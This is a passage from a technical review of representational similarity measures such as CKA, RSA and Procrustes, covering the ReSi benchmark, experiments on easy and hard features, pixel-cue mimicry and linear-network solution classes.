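| Augmentation | 0, 20, 80% of edges dropped | SST2: 0, 100% of words; MNLI: 0, 25, 100% (ALBERT: 0, 100%) | Noise variance up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 |

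Some combinations are missing because the training did not have the intended effect. For example, the vision Transformers behaved much the same at every noise level, so the augmentation test excludes them. SmolLM2 has no augmentation test.

### Layer order and differences in output

The layer-order test needs no special training. It assumes that two layers become less alike the more layers lie between them. If layers j and k both lie between layers i and l, a measure should satisfy

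m(layer i, layer l) ≤ m(layer j, layer k)

where m is the similarity score. Unlike the layer-matching test of 2019, this test makes comparisons within a single network, so it does not assume that two copies do the same work at the same depth. It does assume that information passes through every layer in turn. Shortcut connections could break that assumption, so Klabunde and colleagues read the activations only at points that no such connection bypasses.

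The two remaining tests check similarity scores against the predictions of ten networks that differ only in their random seed. One test correlates the similarity of each pair of networks with the gap in their accuracy. The other correlates it with how much their outputs differ on individual inputs, measured by disagreement or Jensen–Shannon divergence. ReSi reports Spearman correlations, with the sign set so that a higher value means the similarity measure did better.

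### What a score of 0.38 means

For the synthetic families, the basic requirement is an inequality. If networks A and A′ belong to the same group and B belongs to another, then

m(A, A′) > m(A, B)

The conformity rate is the share of such comparisons that a measure gets right. Three groups of five models give 600 comparisons, because there are 15 choices of A, four of A′ and ten of B. Random scores would get half of them right.

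ReSi's main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well the similarity score identifies within-group pairs. The pairs are ranked from most to least similar, and at each within-group pair, the share of within-group pairs is calculated among all pairs up to and including it. The AUPRC is essentially the average of these shares, and it is 1 if all the within-group pairs come first.

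If the scores have nothing to do with the groups, the AUPRC should be close to the share of all pairs that are within a group. That share depends on the number of groups, and every ReSi test ends up with two or three. Two groups of five networks form 45 pairs, of which 20 are within a group, so chance would be about 0.44. Three groups of five form 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group, so chance would be about 0.29.

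The published results point to a lower baseline, though. In the augmentation test with BERT on MNLI, which has three groups, PWCCA has a conformity rate of 0.49, no better than tossing a coin, and its AUPRC is only 0.18. Other measures with conformity rates near one half also score around 0.2 with three groups and around 0.33 with two. These values make sense if ReSi scores each group in turn and then averages. One group out of three has 10 pairs of its own and 50 pairs with outsiders:

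| Number of groups | Chance if each pair counts once | Chance if each group is scored in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20/45 = 0.44 | 10/35 = 0.29 |
| 3 | 30/105 = 0.29 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| 5 | 50/300 = 0.17 | 10/110 = 0.09 |

Random orderings of such short lists have an average AUPRC slightly above these shares, about 0.35 for two groups and 0.22 for three. An AUPRC of 0.38 is therefore barely better than chance with two groups but clearly better than chance with three.

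### No measure wins everywhere

Klabunde and colleagues report full results for one example from each domain. The table below shows eight of the measures. Each cell gives the result for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, then BERT on SST2, then GraphSAGE on Flickr. The layer order column gives Spearman correlations, for which chance is 0, and the other columns give AUPRC. BERT's augmentation test has two groups and all the others have three.

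| Measure | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.96 / 0.89 |
| RSA | 0.75 / 0.48 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Procrustes, equal norms | 0.72 / 0.49 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Procrustes, size kept | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.89 / 1.00 |
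| Linear regression | 0.91 / 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.99 / 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.40 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Jaccard, k = 10 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.39 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.96 / 0.97 |
| PWCCA | 0.81 / 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.99 / 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.11 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 / 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.36 / 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.44 |

PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but gets only 0.11 on ResNet18. Layer width may explain this, as it probably did when the CCA family failed at layer matching on a convolutional network. GraphSAGE and BERT have inner layers of equal width, while the layers that ReSi compares in ResNet18 widen from 128 channels to 512. A second possible cause is that convolutional layers have a value for every channel at every position in the image, which gives them more columns than there are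 inputs. For measures that cannot handle this, Klabunde and colleagues treated positions as extra rows and kept only every 49th row. They call this workaround suboptimal, and it means that not all measures were applied to the same matrices.

CKA separates the shortcut groups perfectly for GraphSAGE and ResNet18 but scores only 0.38 for BERT on SST2, its lowest score among the language models. With three groups that is still better than chance, and the conformity rate is 0.70. CKA scores 0.59 for BERT on MNLI, and for SmolLM2 it scores 0.87 on SST2 and 0.94 on MNLI. One plausible explanation for BERT's low score on SST2 is that a classifier with two classes puts most of the variance in its last layer along the line from negative to positive. CKA would then give that direction nearly all the weight, so networks that rely on different cues could still look alike. Jaccard similarity, which depends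 on each sentence's ten nearest neighbours, does better at 0.64.

Klabunde and colleagues summarise the results by ranking the measures within each combination of test, dataset and architecture and comparing the distributions of ranks. CKA comes first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity leads in vision, although hardly anyone had used it there. Neighbour-based measures also do well on graphs. Procrustes with equal norms stays in the top half in all three domains, which fits the view of Ding and colleagues that it is consistent rather than outstanding. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour-based measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard for vision.

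These ranks don't show how large the differences are. In the shortcut test with ResNet18, twelve of the 24 measures score 1.00 and three more score 0.99. Two measures that score 0.97 therefore come sixteenth, although they separate the groups almost perfectly. The dot is too easy to detect for the test to distinguish between good measures.

The accuracy test may be too noisy to rank the measures. The highest of its 72 correlations in the main examples is 0.42. CKA's correlation is 0.36 for ResNet18, but it ranges from −0.26 to 0.16 for the six other image architectures trained on ImageNet100, and the average over all seven is 0.01. Each of the ten networks appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so a single unusual network can shift the result. Ordinary significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

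Differences in output are easier to track than differences in accuracy, which makes sense because accuracy is coarser. When output differences are measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, RSA and Procrustes with equal norms both reach 0.63 for GraphSAGE, and a neighbour-based measure reaches 0.56 for BERT. For anyone who regards output differences as the best ground truth, Klabunde and colleagues recommend RSA for graphs, distance correlation for language and Jaccard for vision. Only the choice for graphs differs from their overall recommendations.

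### Whether to keep the size of a representation

ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in how they prepare the data. Both centre the columns, but only one then scales each matrix to norm 1, which removes any difference in overall size.

This small step can change the result greatly. In the label test with BERT on SST2, keeping the size raises the AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.86. In the augmentation test on OGBN-Arxiv, it raises the scores for all three graph architectures from between 0.72 and 0.74 to 1.00. But for GraphSAGE on Flickr, it lowers the correlation with output divergence from 0.63 to −0.18.

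Klabunde and colleagues suggest that when scaling consistently worsens the results, the magnitude of the activations may carry meaning that a measure should capture. That is possible, but magnitude can also separate groups for a trivial reason. Networks trained in different ways may end up with larger or smaller activations whatever they have learned, and a measure that keeps magnitude would then group them correctly without comparing how they arrange the inputs. Keeping magnitude also does not always worsen the results when networks differ only in their seed. For BERT on SST2, it raises the correlation with output divergence from 0.40 to 0.49.

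A measure can score well on the label test while comparing very little about two networks. With BERT on SST2, concentricity difference has one of the best scores, 0.96. It averages the cosine between each input's activations and the mean activation in each network, then takes the difference between the two averages. Two networks could have the same concentricity and group the sentences in entirely different ways. CKA, which compares the arrangement of every pair of sentences, scores 0.59. Concentricity difference scores well because memorising random labels happens to change concentricity, but in the shortcut test on the same dataset it scores only 0.27.

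### Networks that memorise different noise

The label test on graphs has its own problem, because Klabunde and colleagues drew new random labels for every seed. The five networks in the fully random group therefore memorised five unrelated sets of labels, and it is hard to see why they should resemble each other more than they resemble a network with mostly correct labels.

Suppose a measure sensibly gives higher scores to pairs of networks that have learned more of the same true labels. The five networks trained on correct labels are then the most alike, and their group gets an AUPRC of 1. Networks trained with 25 percent random labels are less like each other than like the clean networks, but more alike than any pair that includes a fully random network. Their 10 pairs rank after 25 between-group pairs and before another 25, which gives an AUPRC of 0.17. The fully random networks are the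 least alike, so their pairs rank last and their group gets 0.10. The average AUPRC is 0.42, and the conformity rate is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50.

The results on Cora match this almost exactly. CKA has an AUPRC of 0.43, 0.42 and 0.42 on the three standard graph architectures, with conformity rates of 0.55, 0.51 and 0.51. Procrustes with equal norms and Jaccard similarity give nearly the same figures. These measures are probably correct in rating the networks in the random group as dissimilar to each other, but the test counts this as failure.

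The IMD score does much better on Cora, with 0.73, 0.97 and 0.84. It compares the overall shape of two clouds of points without checking which point belongs to which input, so two networks can count as alike if both scramble the inputs to the same degree. Whether this is an advantage depends on what one means by similar. The conflict does not arise in the same way on OGBN-Arxiv, where CKA reaches 1.00 with all three architectures and the IMD score reaches it with two.

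### Accuracy as the check on the families

Klabunde and colleagues used accuracy to check the families of models. For shortcuts, accuracy directly tests whether a network used the cue. They also found weaker cases, such as the Cora dataset, where the networks could learn the training labels without the cue and the groups differed less.

ALBERT on SST2 failed the accuracy check because its accuracy was about the same with and without augmentation. The description of the check excludes this case, but the full results still include it, and it serves as a useful control. When the measures compare the activations that ALBERT passes to its classifier, their conformity rates lie between 0.40 and 0.59, so none of them showed a clear effect of augmentation on the representations either.

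However, accuracy can't confirm everything the design requires. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns, and that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently inside. Five networks could all rely on the coloured dot and still represent it in five different ways, and a measure that detected those differences would score lower. Choosing the settings by accuracy also makes the families less independent of behaviour than the phrase "grounding by design" suggests, because the remaining groups are those whose behaviour differs most.

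This check is also why every test except layer order uses only the last hidden layer. The classifier reads that layer directly, so the network's predictions show whether the layer reflects the shortcut, which they wouldn't show for an earlier layer. ReSi therefore provides little guidance for comparing middle layers, where a network may have processed the cue but not yet determined a class. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that one could extend the tests by training a simple classifier on an earlier layer and checking that it shows the same pattern of behaviour as the whole network.

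Even within the last layer, the choice of representation can matter as much as the choice of measure. BERT and ALBERT produce a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), plus one for a special token that the classifier reads. ReSi compares networks first by the special token and then by the average over all tokens. In the label test with ALBERT on MNLI, CKA scores 0.84 with the special token and 0.43 with the average. In the shortcut test with BERT on MNLI, switching from the special token to the average raises PWCCA's score from 0.56, which ranks near the middle of the measures, to 0.83, the best score.

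### Testing a new measure on the same networks

The released networks let researchers test a new measure without training their own networks. *From Layers to Networks* uses them to test measures from diffusion geometry, which describes a set of points through a random walk among them. A table P gives the probability of stepping from each input i to each input j.

To obtain P, take the centred table of inner products that CKA uses, K, and add it to a table in which every step is equally likely:

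P = 1/n + αK

Here n is the number of inputs, 1/n stands for a table with that value in every cell, and α is a scaling factor small enough that no probability is negative. CKA removes constants by centring and ignores overall scale, so it gives the same score whether computed from P or K. P also allows operations that would make no sense with K.

One option is to let the walk take several steps, which brings in neighbours of neighbours and gives a multi-scale version of CKA. Another is to multiply the tables from several layers of one network. A step from i to j in the product requires some input that is close to i in one layer and close to j in another. The product therefore keeps structure that the layers share and weakens structure found in only one. Comparing the products of two networks gives a score for whole networks instead of single layers, which the paper calls AD-CKA, after "alternating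 diffusion". Multiplying too many tables makes every step equally likely again, so these experiments used at most eight layers.

On SST2, the new measure often beats all 24 measures in ReSi. On MNLI, with the same architectures and the same choice of layers, it does not:

| Networks and test | SST2: best of the 24 | SST2: AD-CKA | MNLI: best of the 24 | MNLI: AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy gap | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
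| SmolLM2, accuracy gap | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| BERT, output divergence | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| SmolLM2, output divergence | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.31 |

A version based on distance correlation does even better for SmolLM2's output divergence on SST2, with a correlation of 0.74, but its correlation on MNLI is −0.34. It also beats all 24 measures in ReSi for accuracy gaps with the two VGG networks, though its correlations there are only 0.32 and 0.19. Results on graphs are mixed, and correlations in the accuracy test are negative for both vision Transformers.

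The MNLI results make it hard to accept as a general rule that combining layers is especially valuable for language Transformers, as *From Layers to Networks* concludes. The choice of layers is another reason for caution, because it changes with the architecture and the test. For BERT, the accuracy test uses layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, while the output test uses only layers 11 and 12. With 45 overlapping pairs per test, trying several sets of layers could easily produce a good correlation by chance. The "best of the 24" also benefits from being picked after the results were known, but that does not explain why the new measure's correlation changes sign between datasets.

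The stronger evidence comes from outside ReSi. On the challenge set of Ding and colleagues, with 100 copies of BERT that differ in both training seeds, AD-CKA uses all eight layers, so there is no choice of layer to make. Its correlation with the accuracy gap is 0.41 for antonyms, where the highest earlier figure was 0.24, from Procrustes, and 0.20 for numerical reasoning, where the highest was 0.12, from CKA. The comparison is not exact because the earlier figures are averages over separate layers, some of which may be uninformative.

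One of the new results on ReSi's synthetic families needs checking. *From Layers to Networks* reports 1.00 for multi-scale CKA in the shortcut test with BERT on SST2, where linear CKA scores 0.38 and none of the 24 measures exceeds 0.64. But the final multi-scale score is a weighted average, two thirds from the ordinary measure and one third from the two-step version, and in the label test on the same dataset, using the multi-scale version makes almost no difference (0.61 against 0.59). Distance correlation also rises from 0.39 to 1.00 in the shortcut test when the multi-scale version is used. The older measures' figures are identical to those that ReSi published, so the jumps could come from a difference in how the two teams ran the test. Computing ordinary CKA again with the newer code would show whether they do.

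## Networks trained on easy and hard features with a known overlap

Models in the same ReSi group share a training recipe but may not compute the same thing. Another design specifies which functions each network must compute. If one network has to output two functions of its input, f and g, and a second has to output f and h, they share exactly one task. A measure that reflects shared computation should rate them less similar than a pair that shares both tasks and more similar than a pair that shares none. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built a family of such networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, extending a design that Hermann and Lampinen (2020) introduced in *What shapes feature representations?*

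### Two features, both learned perfectly

The basic network receives a list of zeros and ones, passes it through four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and gives two yes-or-no answers:

easy = A

hard = (B + C + D + E) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are on. The remaining inputs are noise. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to compute the easy feature but is useless for the hard one, because flipping any of the four inputs flips the hard feature, and knowing three of them gives no information about it. The two features are statistically independent, and after training on 4,096 examples the network gets both right on every new example.

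Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represents each feature. They used the R² of linear predictivity, but predicted the layer's activations from the feature's value instead of from another network's activations. This R² is the share of the layer's variance that the feature explains. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports a share of over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. The output layer computes each feature with one weighted sum, so their use there does not require a tenfold difference.

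The first two principal components separate the inputs only by the easy feature. With just those two, the network still classifies the easy feature perfectly but performs at chance on the hard one, and it needs at least four components to exceed chance. Each additional easy task moves the hard feature one component later.

The hard feature might explain only a small share of variance because the regression had missed its real representation. To check this, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, and added multiples of that difference to the layer's activations. For every test input, they could flip the network's answer on either feature without changing its answer on the other, unless the addition was extremely large. A smaller addition was enough to flip the answer on the hard feature, as one would expect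 if the representations of its two values lie closer together.

### The expected table and the one RSA gives

The similarities that RSA measures can be shown in grids with one row and one column for each combination of tasks, where darker squares mean higher average similarity between networks. With five networks per combination, these grids look quite different from what we would expect if similarity followed shared computation. In that case, the diagonal, where both networks learned the same tasks, would be darkest, squares for networks with one task in common would be paler, and squares for networks with none would be palest.

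| Networks compared | Tasks in common | Expected similarity | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard task, against easy only | One | Middling | Very high |
| Easy and hard task, against hard only | One | Middling | Very low |
| Hard only, two seeds | All | Highest | Not especially high |
| Several hard tasks, two seeds | All | Highest | Lower than in the next row |
| Several hard tasks, against several easy tasks on the same inputs | None | Low | Higher than in the row above |

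Hermann and Lampinen found the first of these patterns in 2020, using XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is on) as the hard feature. The tenfold gap in variance is enough to produce it. Suppose a network trained on both tasks holds the easy pattern with a variance of 10, the hard pattern with a variance of 1, and nothing else. Its linear CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a network that holds only the easy pattern, and 1/√101, or 0.10, with one that holds only the hard pattern. The same effect put Z closer to Y than X in the example of three small networks. Hermann and Lampinen also got much the same pattern with CKA as with RSA on their trained networks. In the later family, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance, or from ordinary to rank correlation, made no qualitative difference.

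Variance alone doesn't explain the last two rows of the table. Two networks that held only the same hard pattern would have a CKA of 1, so something in the hard networks must differ from one seed to the next. Hermann and Lampinen saw the same thing in image classifiers trained to name the shape, colour or texture of a drawn object. The average RSA score was 0.624 for two networks trained on shape but only 0.408 for two trained on texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks scored 0.619. Pairs trained on the same task still scored higher than pairs trained on different tasks, so the broad order was right. But a score of 0.4 can come from either kind of pair, depending on how hard the task is, and someone comparing unfamiliar systems wouldn't know which.

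### Learning order and the several ways to compute XOR

Networks learn easy features first. The easy feature can be decoded from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, and training raises that accuracy almost immediately. The easy feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after that, and it grows fastest while the network is learning the hard feature. The easy feature's early lead could therefore fully explain its larger share of the variance.

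Hard features also differ from easy ones in how many ways there are to compute them. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two networks that compute XOR from two hidden units. One has a unit for AND and a unit for OR, and subtracts the first from the second. The other has one unit that responds only to the input 01 and one that responds only to 10, and adds them. Their distances between inputs are:

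| Pair of inputs | AND and OR units | One unit for 01, one for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The two networks agree on every output, but the correlation between the two columns of distances, taken over all six pairs, is −0.79. Other measures give only somewhat higher scores. Linear CKA is 0.20, and a linear regression from either network explains a third of the variance in the other. That third is XOR itself, which both networks contain exactly. The other two thirds come from the intermediate steps, which are uncorrelated between the networks. Solutions for a linear feature don't differ in this way, because all the natural ways of encoding it are equivalent up to a linear map. Trained networks do not reach negative scores, probably because a wide layer contains pieces of both solutions, but each network is still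 likely to contain more of one than the other.

To separate the two causes, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann varied the training order and the way they measured the hard feature. In some runs, the network mastered the hard feature before it started on the easy one. They ran two regressions, one from the hard feature's value and one from a set of indicators, one for each possible pattern of its inputs. Four inputs have 16 patterns, and any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 indicators. The second regression therefore captures every intermediate step that depends only on those inputs, whichever solution the network has found.

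| Training | Hard feature measured by its value | Hard feature measured by all its input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features at once | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still far ahead |
| Hard feature first | Gap narrower, easy feature still ahead | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

Neither change closes the gap alone, but the two together do. The evidence for learning order is stronger, because the experimenters intervened on it. The regression on all patterns also counts variance that merely reflects which inputs were on, whether or not the network uses that information for the hard answer. In an untrained network, these patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature does, so part of what closes the gap may be left over from the initial weights. This might also explain why networks trained on hard tasks resemble networks trained on easy tasks with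 the same inputs, since both carry traces of the raw inputs. Hermann and Lampinen found that untrained networks, too, are more similar to networks trained on an easy feature than to those trained on a hard one.

A feature's share of the variance also depends on how common it is and, in Transformers, on where it appears in the output. A feature present in 10 percent of the training examples takes up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, and features that a Transformer has to report earlier take up more. The bias towards easy features can also reverse. Small networks trained to convergence with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the common optimiser Adam can end up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly. ResNets that classify a single object represent its shape most strongly, although they learn its colour first, but adding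 two irrelevant objects to the picture makes them represent colour more strongly than shape. So it would be hard to correct a similarity score for these effects without already knowing what the network computes and how it learned to.

### Different features, same geometry

In the experiments so far, RSA missed computations that two networks shared. It can also give a high score to networks that rely on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such a case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using CIFAR-10 photographs and VGG-16, a convolutional network.

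They first trained a network on the ordinary photographs and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added one coloured pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the class. A search procedure chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.9 with the network's distances between the classes. For example, if the network placed cats and dogs close together, their pixels were close together on the image. In other versions of the dataset, the distances between pixels were unrelated to the network's distances or negatively correlated with them.

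Networks trained on the altered photographs classified them perfectly but fell to near chance when the pixel was missing. The original network performed the same with or without the pixel, so the two kinds of network used entirely different information. Yet when the test images contained the matched pixels, their RSA score was close to that of two normally trained networks. The score was much lower with the other two arrangements, and it was low for all three when the test images had no pixels added.

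The similarity score depended on where the pixels were. Dujmović and colleagues argue that it would not have if the networks had learned similar features and differed only in the classifier on top. The networks in this experiment had all started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so some ordinary visual features may have survived in them. A second experiment avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on a small planted patch, then comparing them with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects. With well-placed patches, these networks matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures did. The main comparison used only the 28 distances between eight categories, but the full table of distances between 3,200 images gave a similar result.

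Both experiments fitted the pixel positions to the target, and such a fit is unlikely to arise by accident. The last experiment therefore placed the pixels without using brain data. Dujmović and colleagues instead followed the hierarchy of the categories, keeping animate things together and, within that group, separating faces from bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain recordings as well as networks trained on natural images did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any feature that varies with a hierarchy like this, such as colour or texture, could produce the same match. Dujmović and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show whether this has happened in published comparisons of networks and brains.

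The mimicry is possible because cue and content agree in every test image. ReSi's shortcut test removes this correlation by giving the test inputs random cues, which may be why RSA could separate the groups so well there. Dujmović and colleagues similarly recommend that brain comparisons use more varied images and controlled experiments in which the candidate features vary independently.

### Small Transformers that match brackets

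The same disagreement between similarity and function appears in a task closer to language. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. In a known solution, the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second finds the latest bracket at the current depth. The trained networks resembled this solution, so the experimenters had a good idea of where in the networks to look for each step.

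The experimenters compared the second layer's queries and keys, the two sets of activations whose match determines which earlier position the layer attends to. The networks came in five widths from 16 to 256, with three seeds for each. To measure functional similarity, they counted how often two networks of the same width predicted the same closing bracket.

All the networks learned to handle new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly, but they differed on out-of-distribution strings, which were nested more deeply than any in training. As width increased, the networks' internal representations became more similar between seeds, as measured by CKA, but their agreement on these deeper strings went down.

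CKA may still have been right about the queries and keys. When Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison elsewhere in the network, the similarity of the second layer's feed-forward outputs tracked the agreement in predictions more closely over training, so the differences in behaviour may have come from there. Procrustes and PWCCA also gave different results for how similarity changed with width. With three seeds per width, each average covers only three pairs of networks, so the trend across widths is more informative than any single value. Still, the experimenters chose the queries and keys because these were central to a solution they largely understood, and the choice misled them. Researchers would have even less to guide that choice in a model nobody has reverse-engineered.

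### Is the measure wrong, or the expectation?

One could accept all of these results and still deny that any measure made a mistake. A network that computes XOR through AND and OR does something different from one that detects 01 and 10, so a score of their internal geometry ought to be low. The expected grid would then be wrong, because it counted tasks and not the steps used to solve them. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves in the 2025 paper and have some sympathy for it. They grant that the differences in strength determine how large a disturbance will change an answer, and that a new classifier trained on top of the network tends to rely on the easy feature when both features are highly predictive. They reply that the inference remains biased even if the representation isn't, because someone who concludes from a high score that two networks do the same job will be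 wrong in a predictable direction.

Those who hold that a representation is just a pattern of similarities make a similar reply to Dujmović and colleagues. By that definition, the pixel network and the ordinary network did represent the pictures alike. But the similarity disappeared when the pixels were removed, so even by this definition a score describes two networks only on a particular set of images. Researchers also can't use the score to determine whether a visual system recognises objects by their shape or by how shiny they are, which is usually the question.

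The reply is more convincing for XOR than for learning order, and the two could be tested separately. The test for XOR would be to group networks trained on a hard task by the intermediate steps they use, then compare scores within and between groups. If pairs of networks that use the same steps score high and other pairs score low, RSA has found a real difference, and the low average for hard tasks is correct. None of the experiments above did this, and the grouping may be difficult. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed 56 logical formulas equivalent to XOR and looked for only two candidate algorithms inside one small trained network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total, and there is no agreed criterion for choosing among them.

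To study learning order, it is useful to compare networks that end up with the same steps at different strengths. Rescaling the directions of each representation to equal variance should then bring the similarity scores back up. If it does, the low scores reflected strength and not a different method of computing the answer. Strength may still matter to somebody who cares about robustness to noise, but not to somebody who only wants to know which functions a network can compute. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider codes that differ in geometry but serve equally well for a whole class of tasks. They likewise argue that whether a measure should register the difference depends on the scientific goal.

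If the goal is to learn what networks do, the evidence favours the critics. The networks trained on easy tasks match the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks match each other, but they can't solve the hard tasks. No account of intermediate steps makes them a better substitute. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports a compatible result from removing parts of networks. Every measure it tested responded more to changes in what a linear classifier could read from a layer than to changes in the network's own performance. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, for linear networks, RSA reliably reflects function only where further constraints leave a single possible geometry.

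A measure that ignored variance would not solve the problem. The last hidden layer in the two-feature network has 64 units and feeds two outputs, so at most two directions in it can affect the answers. Weighting all 64 directions equally would let the easy and hard features count equally, but it would also give at least 62/64 of the weight to directions that don't affect the answers. Comparing only the two useful directions would produce the expected grid, but that amounts to comparing the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that new measures or interventions will be enough on their own, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for strong signals. They recommend describing behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for what in the representation accounts for each part of it. In the two-feature network, that would quickly show that the dominant pattern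 can't explain the answers to the hard question.

Lampinen and colleagues extend the argument to an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the ordinary computation would have produced at that step. The encrypted and ordinary versions therefore perform the same computation step by step, but a similarity measure should find almost nothing in common between them, because the encryption is designed to hide the ordinary results. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar pressure towards efficiency may be part of why trained networks and brains so often have representations that can be compared.

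## Networks with the same outputs and different hidden layers

Encryption disguises a computation on purpose, but ordinary networks can also produce identical outputs from very different hidden layers. For one simple kind of network, Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out every hidden layer that solves a given task. The networks in *Not all solutions are created equal* have two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. The first weight matrix, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns those into the output:

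ŷ = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The original and modified networks are therefore known to compute the same function, so a measure of what networks compute should score them as identical.

### Stretched units and idle units

Suppose a network has two hidden units that follow the patterns a and b from the earlier example with four inputs, and that it outputs both patterns unchanged. Let Q multiply the first unit by t. The hidden units then follow ta and b, and the new readout divides the first one by t, which restores the original output. Linear CKA between the old and new hidden layers is

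(16t² + 16) / (√32 · √(16t⁴ + 16)) = (t² + 1) / (√2 · √(t⁴ + 1))

The score is 1 at t = 1, 0.78 at t = 3 and 0.71 at t = 10, and it approaches 1/√2 (about 0.707) as t grows, even though the network computes the same function for every t. In a wider layer the score can fall much further. If p uncorrelated units have equal variance and one is stretched, the limit is 1/√p, which is 0.1 for 100 units.

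CCA and linear regression ignore the stretch, but a different change defeats them. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output, so it can respond to anything. Give each of two networks the units a and b plus one idle unit, and let the two idle units be uncorrelated with each other and with everything else. (This takes more than four inputs.) The scores are then as follows, with Procrustes given as the cosine after the best rotation, so that 1 means identical in every column:

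| Difference between the networks | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Regression R² | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit stretched by 3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One idle unit each, as strong as a and b | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One idle unit each, three times as strong | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

No formula that uses only the activations could fix this, because the activations don't show which units are idle. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and SVCCA, like CKA, depend only on the hidden representations, so they can also err in the other direction. If one network outputs only a, another outputs only b, and both have the hidden units (a, b), every measure in the table scores them as identical.

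### Four classes of solution

If its hidden layer is not a bottleneck, a two-layer linear network can match but not beat an ordinary linear regression from inputs to targets. Braun, Grant and Saxe classify the networks that match it by what other quantities they minimise. In the table, H is the matrix of hidden activations on all the training inputs, and the similarity matrix contains the inner products between inputs that CKA starts from.

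| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Activations and readout, ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

A general solution has so much freedom partly because of Q and partly because the inputs may vary in ways that don't matter for the task. The first layer can pass this irrelevant variation into the hidden layer, as long as the readout removes it from the output. Least-squares solutions differ from general ones only in how they treat input directions that never occur in the training data, so their hidden layers can vary just as much on the training inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe call the hidden representations of both kinds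 of solution task-agnostic.

A representation is called task-specific if the training data determine its whole similarity matrix, as in the two minimum-norm classes. Individual units can still differ, because any rotation of the hidden layer is allowed and leaves the matrix unchanged. The two classes generally have different matrices, but the matrices are the same if the inputs are whitened, meaning that all input directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

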